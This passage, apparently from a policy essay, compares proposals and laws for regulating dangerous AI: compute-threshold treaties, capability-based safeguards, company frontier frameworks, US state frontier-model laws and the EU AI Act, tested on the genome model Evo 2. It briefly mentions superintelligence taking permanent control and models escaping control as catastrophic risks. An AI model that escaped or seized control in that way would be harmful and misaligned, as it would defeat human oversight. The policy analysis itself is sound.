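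The statement doesn't explain how a prohibition would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty that would establish one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitors those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, because otherwise models could keep improving within the limits.

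Scher and colleagues give a reason for putting general systems first even if specialised ones are dangerous. They think humanity would probably survive the harms that people could do with AI tools, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks and police states, but could not recover from a superintelligence that had taken permanent control. This is a good reason to rank loss of control above misuse, but a government that also wants to prevent survivable disasters, such as one that kills ten million people, would need further rules for AI tools.

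### Tracking particular abilities

The other proposal comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AGI is too vague an idea to base policy on. Abilities develop unevenly, so there will be no clear moment when AGI arrives. An AI system might threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. They would base decisions on three abilities instead:

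- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- expert-level virology
- AI research and development with no human involvement

The first two could do great damage by themselves, and the third is on the list because it could produce all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superintelligence, a term they do find useful, would probably come from many copies of an automated AI researcher designing their own successors. They therefore share Aguirre's fear of a very broad system, but would watch for the narrower skill of AI research that leads to one.

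Each ability needs its own safeguards. In biology, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to check customers' identities and let only verified researchers use the dangerous functions. They think it would be irresponsible to publish the parameters of a model that could create weapons of mass destruction, because nobody can recall a published model and users can easily remove its safeguards. Against automated AI research, they rely mainly on deterrence. If a state tried to build superintelligence before its rivals, it could expect them to sabotage its data centres.

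Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because no state could check that the others had stopped. Scher and colleagues propose checking by counting chips, since the most advanced training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues can't easily dismiss this, because they also want governments to know where every advanced chip is, though their aim is to keep chips from terrorists. The two groups disagree more about whether the United States and China would accept limits on themselves. Counting chips would also do little to control a specialised system as small as AlphaFold.

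A list of abilities may omit a skill that someone later turns into a weapon. Even a good list goes out of date because, as Sotala points out, the danger of a skill depends on its surroundings. Tests can also miss an ability that is on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that users can improve a model after its release, well beyond what the first safety tests found. But governments can add to a list, and each item gives testers something definite to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing whether amateurs in a secure setting can make a powerful weapon with AI, and the laboratory trial with beginners was a harmless version of this. Testers cannot run a comparable trial for AGI until people agree on what it is. Hendrycks later led an attempt to define it, but one of his co-authors had doubts about the scoring.

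### Levels inside AI companies

The largest AI companies already work with separate lists of abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three categories, each with two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level. It used the same definition of Critical for cybersecurity when it assessed Astra in September 2026.

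| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives beginners real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Does the same to many of the best-protected systems, or invents new kinds of attack from a general goal |
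| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | Automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model can be at a different level in each category, so the framework doesn't need a threshold for general intelligence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones, and treats automated AI research as another danger. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also has separate levels for biology, cyberattacks and AI research.

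The companies disagree about what else belongs on the list. OpenAI tracked persuasion at first and dropped it in 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. Social manipulation is one of Sotala's crucial capabilities and one of Bostrom's six superpowers, so at least one company is probably wrong about it. Each company also writes its own levels, decides whether its models have reached them and can change them when it likes. These companies mostly sell general models, and very few makers of specialised biological tools have any safeguards.

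### What the laws cover

Laws can bind companies that would rather have no levels, but the main ones start with general systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models". New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, which included a minimum training cost of $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version covers the same models as the California law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, whose definitions closely track those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

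The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) defines a frontier model in two stages. It must first be a "foundation model", which has to meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad set of data
- its developer designed it for general output
- people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks

The model must also have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later training. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went to the state's second chamber has the same two stages. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

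Once a model is covered, the laws target particular harms. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes control. Fifty casualties is far below Sotala's ten million deaths, so lawmakers have accepted that a system can do serious harm without being able to govern anyone. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

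These laws therefore use breadth and size to decide who must look for dangerous abilities. That makes sense if such abilities appear first in the largest general models, as hacking abilities seem to have done. It also spares thousands of small firms paperwork about harmless software. The drawback is that these laws don't require developers of narrow models to look for the same abilities.

The European Union's AI Act also focuses on breadth, defining a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rough test: a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which does not qualify because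 it can generate none of these. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the dangers.

### A model trained only on DNA

Evo 2, the genome model from the Arc Institute, is a good test of these definitions. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, so the total is:

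6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the three American state laws. A similar model built with 100 times as much computing power would pass the threshold, and its developer would then have to argue about whether it met all three conditions for a foundation model. DNA from every branch of life could count as a broad set of data, and biologists adapt such models to many tasks, from finding genes to predicting the effects of mutations. But the model could produce only DNA, which is hard to describe as general output, so a court would probably decide that the laws did not apply.

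Even if the rules did apply, a research institute with revenue below $500 million would have light duties. The New York State Senate bill would require it to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to publish an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The EU's AI Act might still treat Evo 2 as a general-purpose model, despite the Commission's test. Under that test, Evo 2 would normally fall outside the definition, like the weather model, because it cannot generate language, even though it took more than 10²³ operations to train. However, the Act's introduction says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the way language models are, should count as general. Evo 2 has 40 billion. An annex also mentions biological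 sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, though only a general-purpose model can be in that category. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a genome model might be exempt even if it counted as general.

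President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with such models directly. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table compares it with the laws and proposals above.

| Rule | Main test | Evo 2 (2 × 10²⁴) | A similar model 100 times as large |
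|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked) | Mainly biological data, over 10²³ operations | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Generality; over 10²³ operations and able to generate language, images or video | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Broad data, general output, many tasks and over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Probably not covered |
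| Aguirre's cap | Over 10²⁷ operations | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The draft treaty is the strictest on Evo 2, although it is meant to prevent superintelligence, which a genome model has little chance of becoming. Unless the coalition made an exception, the treaty would stop useful biology along with dangerous biology. AlphaFold, at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, is below every limit in the table, including the one Biden's order set for biological models. Computing power is a fairly good guide to the abilities of language models but a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised system is.

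Another gap appears when a general system uses a specialised one. The New York State Senate bill excludes harm from a frontier model used with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. Suppose a general agent downloads a biological tool, runs it and passes the results to its user. The agent's developer could argue that the tool did the dangerous part, and the bill does not cover the tool's maker. A court might well reject that argument if the user could not have run the tool alone, but it would probably hear the case only after the harm was done.

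### Rules for biological data

If computing power is a poor guide, lawmakers could regulate the data used to train biological models. The Arc Institute voluntarily left some virus genomes out of Evo 2's training data, but it also published the model, and those genomes are in public databases. In 2025 James Black and colleagues further trained a smaller version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting their sequences. A developer's own filter is therefore weak protection when anyone can get both the model and the data.

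In February 2026 a group of researchers, including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, proposed in *Science* that governments control a small part of biological data. They would sort the data into five levels, similar to the safety levels laboratories use for handling microbes. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that could teach a model how to make a dangerous pathogen worse, such as measurements of how particular mutations help a virus spread. These measurements are expensive and come from few laboratories, so governments may find them easier to control than software.

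Vaccine researchers often need the same data, and controls could slow the work that would protect people in a pandemic. Under the proposal, approved researchers could use the data in secure conditions, much as Hendrycks and colleagues would let verified scientists use the dangerous functions of a general model. The controls would work only if the main countries doing this research adopted them, and they could not remove anything already public.
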